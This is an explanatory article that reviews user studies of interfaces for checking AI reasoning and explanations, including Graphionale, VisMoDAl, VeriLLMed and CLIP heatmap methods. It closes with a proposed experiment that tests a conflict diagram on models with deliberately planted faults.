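A rationale can help a reader judge whether an answer is right even if it omits what drove the answer, as long as its mistakes are easy to spot. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people spot these mistakes more easily in a diagram than in text. The study used 204 participants and puzzles with known answers, whereas the experts who tried M2Lens and POEM mostly explored the tools and gave opinions.

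### From a rationale to an argument graph

Graphionale first gives GPT-5.4 a question and an answer, and the model writes an argument map. Each box holds one claim, and each arrow marks support or an objection. Premises lead to intermediate conclusions and then to the answer. The model then shortens each claim to a few words, such as "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty" in a puzzle about when someone could have visited a park. Users can hover over a box to read the full sentence and can expand or collapse branches.

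Because GPT-5.4 gets the answer in advance, the map is a justification, like the rationales in POEM's worked examples. The experiment can test whether people catch bad reasoning, but not whether they learn what caused a model's answer.

The comparison group read text generated from the same map, with headings and bullet points. This separates the effect of layout from that of content much better than comparing a diagram with a model's usual prose would. The separation is incomplete because the graph hides the full sentences until someone hovers over them, so people using it may have read less of the content. A third group that saw whole sentences in the boxes would show whether the arrows or the shortening made the difference.

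### Opposite effects on verbal and visual puzzles

About half the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. The others solved visual puzzles, in which they chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave a first answer, read the rationale and then gave a final answer. In five of the 15, the rationale supported a wrong answer.

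The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text, in percentage points. The figures marked "about" follow from the study's interaction terms, and Wang and colleagues don't report them as significant.

| Participants' final answer | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rationale | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Was right despite a wrong rationale | +12.7 | −23.3 |
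| Rejected a right rationale | about +3 | +18.6 |

The study doesn't report overall accuracy, but the last two rows allow an estimate. If $w$ is the share of rationales that are wrong, $C$ is the change in the second row and $R$ is the change in the third, accuracy changes by roughly

$$wC - (1-w)R$$

With $w$ at one third, the graph raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on verbal puzzles and lowered it by about 20 on visual ones. The verbal gain depends on how often the model is wrong. If only one rationale in ten were wrong, and the small rise in rejected right answers were real, the graph would lower accuracy on verbal puzzles by about a point.

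On hard verbal puzzles, the graph reduced the share of people who followed a wrong rationale by 19.9 percentage points. It made no reliable difference on easy ones, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale, so the study is a weak test of whether graphs help there. The benefit was concentrated among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph suits verbal puzzles because its arrows match the steps of the argument. In a visual puzzle, people have to check a box about "left-shape sizes" against the grid, and the graph doesn't show them where to look. Participants, including many who had read the text version, asked for highlights on the picture. Wang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, and it matters for multimodal models because their rationales often make claims about images. The study tested only one kind of diagram,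 so a rationale drawn directly on the image might still work well.

### Praise, speed and better decisions

Participants preferred the format that helped them less. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the graph 0.76 points lower than with text for verbal puzzles and 0.74 points higher for visual ones. They also spent less time on each visual puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds, compared with 36.7 with text), but the time didn't differ for verbal puzzles.

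A researcher who had collected only ratings and times for the visual puzzles would have recommended the graph. Ratings partly reflect how pleasant a display is, and a diagram that exposes a model's mistakes can be tiring to use. People may finish faster because they find the evidence sooner or because they stop checking it. Only a task with a known answer can separate these possibilities. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave the same warning about ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

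In the Graphionale study, people reported how much they trusted the rationales overall, but not how confident they were in each answer. The study therefore can't show whether the graph made people more confident in wrong answers, as written explanations did in Hong and Roth's experiment.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found a clearer benefit for school-level maths problems. They gave 125 students solutions, nine in ten of which contained planted errors. Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with an interactive graph and 73.5% with plain text, but always answering "wrong" would have scored 90%. Students also had to name the faulty step, and those results are better evidence. They succeeded 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with text.

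Even this gain may come more from the graph's problem summary and colour-coded quantities than from its boxes and arrows. Two other interactive formats, one with highlighted text and one resembling computer code, had the same two features and also beat plain text, and the three formats didn't differ significantly from one another.

### Two experts and 132 snowy photographs

Trials of visual analytics tools are usually much smaller. *VisMoDAl* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for studying how vision-language models handle damaged images, such as photographs with artificial snow or blur. The tool charts the overall quality of a model's captions, then errors by type, then clusters of similar failures. Two experts, one of them a co-author of the paper, used it on BLIP-2, an old captioning model.

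The other expert examined images with heavy snow and found that the error rate for relations between objects had risen from 57.9% to 72.4%. The expert then chose a cluster of 132 images with many such errors. To test this choice, the researchers retrained BLIP-2 on different sets of snowy images and scored its captions for 1,000 new ones using CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote.

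| Snowy images used for retraining | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 1.042 |
| 132 chosen at random | 1.078 |
| 132 with the highest error rates | 1.075 |
| 132 chosen by the expert | 1.081 |
| 4,000 from the training set | 1.080 |

These are good comparisons, and few trials of this kind include any. Random images produced about nine tenths of the improvement, so the expert's choice added little. The table gives only one score per model, so the remaining difference could be chance. The test measures only how useful the chosen images were as training data. It doesn't show whether the expert's explanation was right or whether the expert would have chosen worse images without the tool.

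### Eight experts and a medical model

*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding mistakes in a language model's medical reasoning. The model, GPT-5-mini, receives only text. The tool compares the model's written reasoning with paths through a database of diseases and symptoms. A Sankey diagram then contrasts the concepts the model moved to with those on the database paths. The mistakes it shows are therefore disagreements with the database, which may be incomplete.

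The case studies involved two experts who had advised on the design for six months. One noticed that the model tended to diagnose infections when patients had fever, even if other findings suggested otherwise. Adding worked examples of non-infectious cases to the prompt corrected all eight errors that fitted this pattern, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. The other expert found a similar problem with itching, and new examples raised accuracy to 85.5%.

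If the first percentage covers all 530 questions in the dataset, the model got about 15 more right, so roughly half the gain came from questions outside the pattern. Worked examples may simply help with diagnosis in general. Adding the same number of unrelated examples would have tested this. Xiang and colleagues say the case studies are not controlled tests of effectiveness.

Six other experts then tried the tool in hour-long sessions. They all said it suited the way they look for errors, and two said it made the work more efficient. They also found problems, such as target nodes that were hard to locate and medical terms that developers might not understand. The experts completed five set tasks, but the paper reports their opinions and not their scores or times, so the interviews support claims about usability much better than claims about efficiency.

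### Heatmaps of paintings

Testing more people doesn't help if the task measures the wrong thing. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compared seven methods for drawing heatmaps for CLIP. The first test compared a box around the heatmap's main hotspot for a word such as "angel" with a box drawn by people. The boxes matched if their overlap covered at least 30% of their combined area. On one set of paintings, a method called CLIP Surgery matched 52.3% of the boxes and LeGrad 43.8%, while the other five matched between 24% and 38%.

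In the second test, 33 people, most with only basic knowledge of art history, marked the relevant parts of seven paintings and ranked the heatmaps by how well they fitted those marks. CLIP Surgery and LeGrad again ranked near the top. People agreed closely on the rankings for "flower" in a Monet (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician.

Both tests give higher scores to heatmaps that highlight what a person would, so they support each other less than they seem to. If CLIP recognised a saint from the gold background, an accurate heatmap would score badly on both. Masking the highlighted regions would test whether CLIP used them. LeGrad also ran on a different version of CLIP from the other six methods, so its results reflect the model as well as the method.

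### Why small trials are still useful

Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, reviewed 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021. About 48% used case studies and 32% used interviews, but fewer than 7% used experiments. Similarly, according to *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), papers on explanation tools often named goals such as trustworthiness but rarely tested them.

There are good reasons for this pattern. An exploratory tool is meant for questions users haven't yet formed, and two experts may reasonably take different routes through the same data. An experiment that forced both to follow one route would be tidier but would no longer test exploration. Specialists are also scarce. For this reason, *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining predictions from weather data, uses three experts rather than a large convenience sample. It proposes longer case studies as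 the next step.

A single case can show that a tool can lead someone to a real fault, as MultiViz did when its users noticed LXMERT's trouble with colour. One expert's confusion can also reveal a design flaw. But a few cases can't show how often users find faults, how often they imagine them, or whether a simpler display would work as well. As a compromise, Zhang suggests running experiments on a system's core components instead of the whole system.

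### A fair test of a conflict diagram

The natural component to test in POEM is the Sankey diagram that sorts clips by agreement and conflict. The control would be a plain table with one row per clip and columns for the correct answer, the model's answers from image, text and both, and the group label. Users could sort and filter the table, see the number of clips in each group and open any clip, as in the diagram. Both displays would contain the same data, so any difference in results would come from the drawing.

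Researchers could plant faults by adding a rule to a working model. One rule might return "positive" whenever the speaker smiles, and another whenever the input includes any video frames. POEM's sentiment case left both explanations open. Both rules would look like image dominance in the diagram, so users would have to open clips in which nobody smiles to tell them apart. Some models should have no planted fault, so that researchers can measure how often people find patterns that aren't there.

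The experiment could run as follows:

1. Each participant examines eight models, four with each display. The researchers vary which models go with which display, and in what order.
2. For each model, the participant picks the fault from a list that includes "none of these" and gives a confidence rating.
3. The participant predicts the model's answers to new clips, including pairs that differ only in whether the speaker smiles.
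4. The researchers record the time, and collect ratings of the display only at the end.

If people identified the fault correctly 50% of the time with the table and 65% with the diagram, an experiment would need about 170 diagnoses per display, or roughly 42 participants, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Graduate students who work with machine learning could take part, so the experiment wouldn't need scarce specialists.

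The predictions in the third step matter most, because someone who has learned only that "the image dominates" will predict the wrong answers for one of the two rules. But planted rules are simpler than most natural faults. A good result would show that people can read the diagram, but specialists would still need to try it on models with unknown faults.
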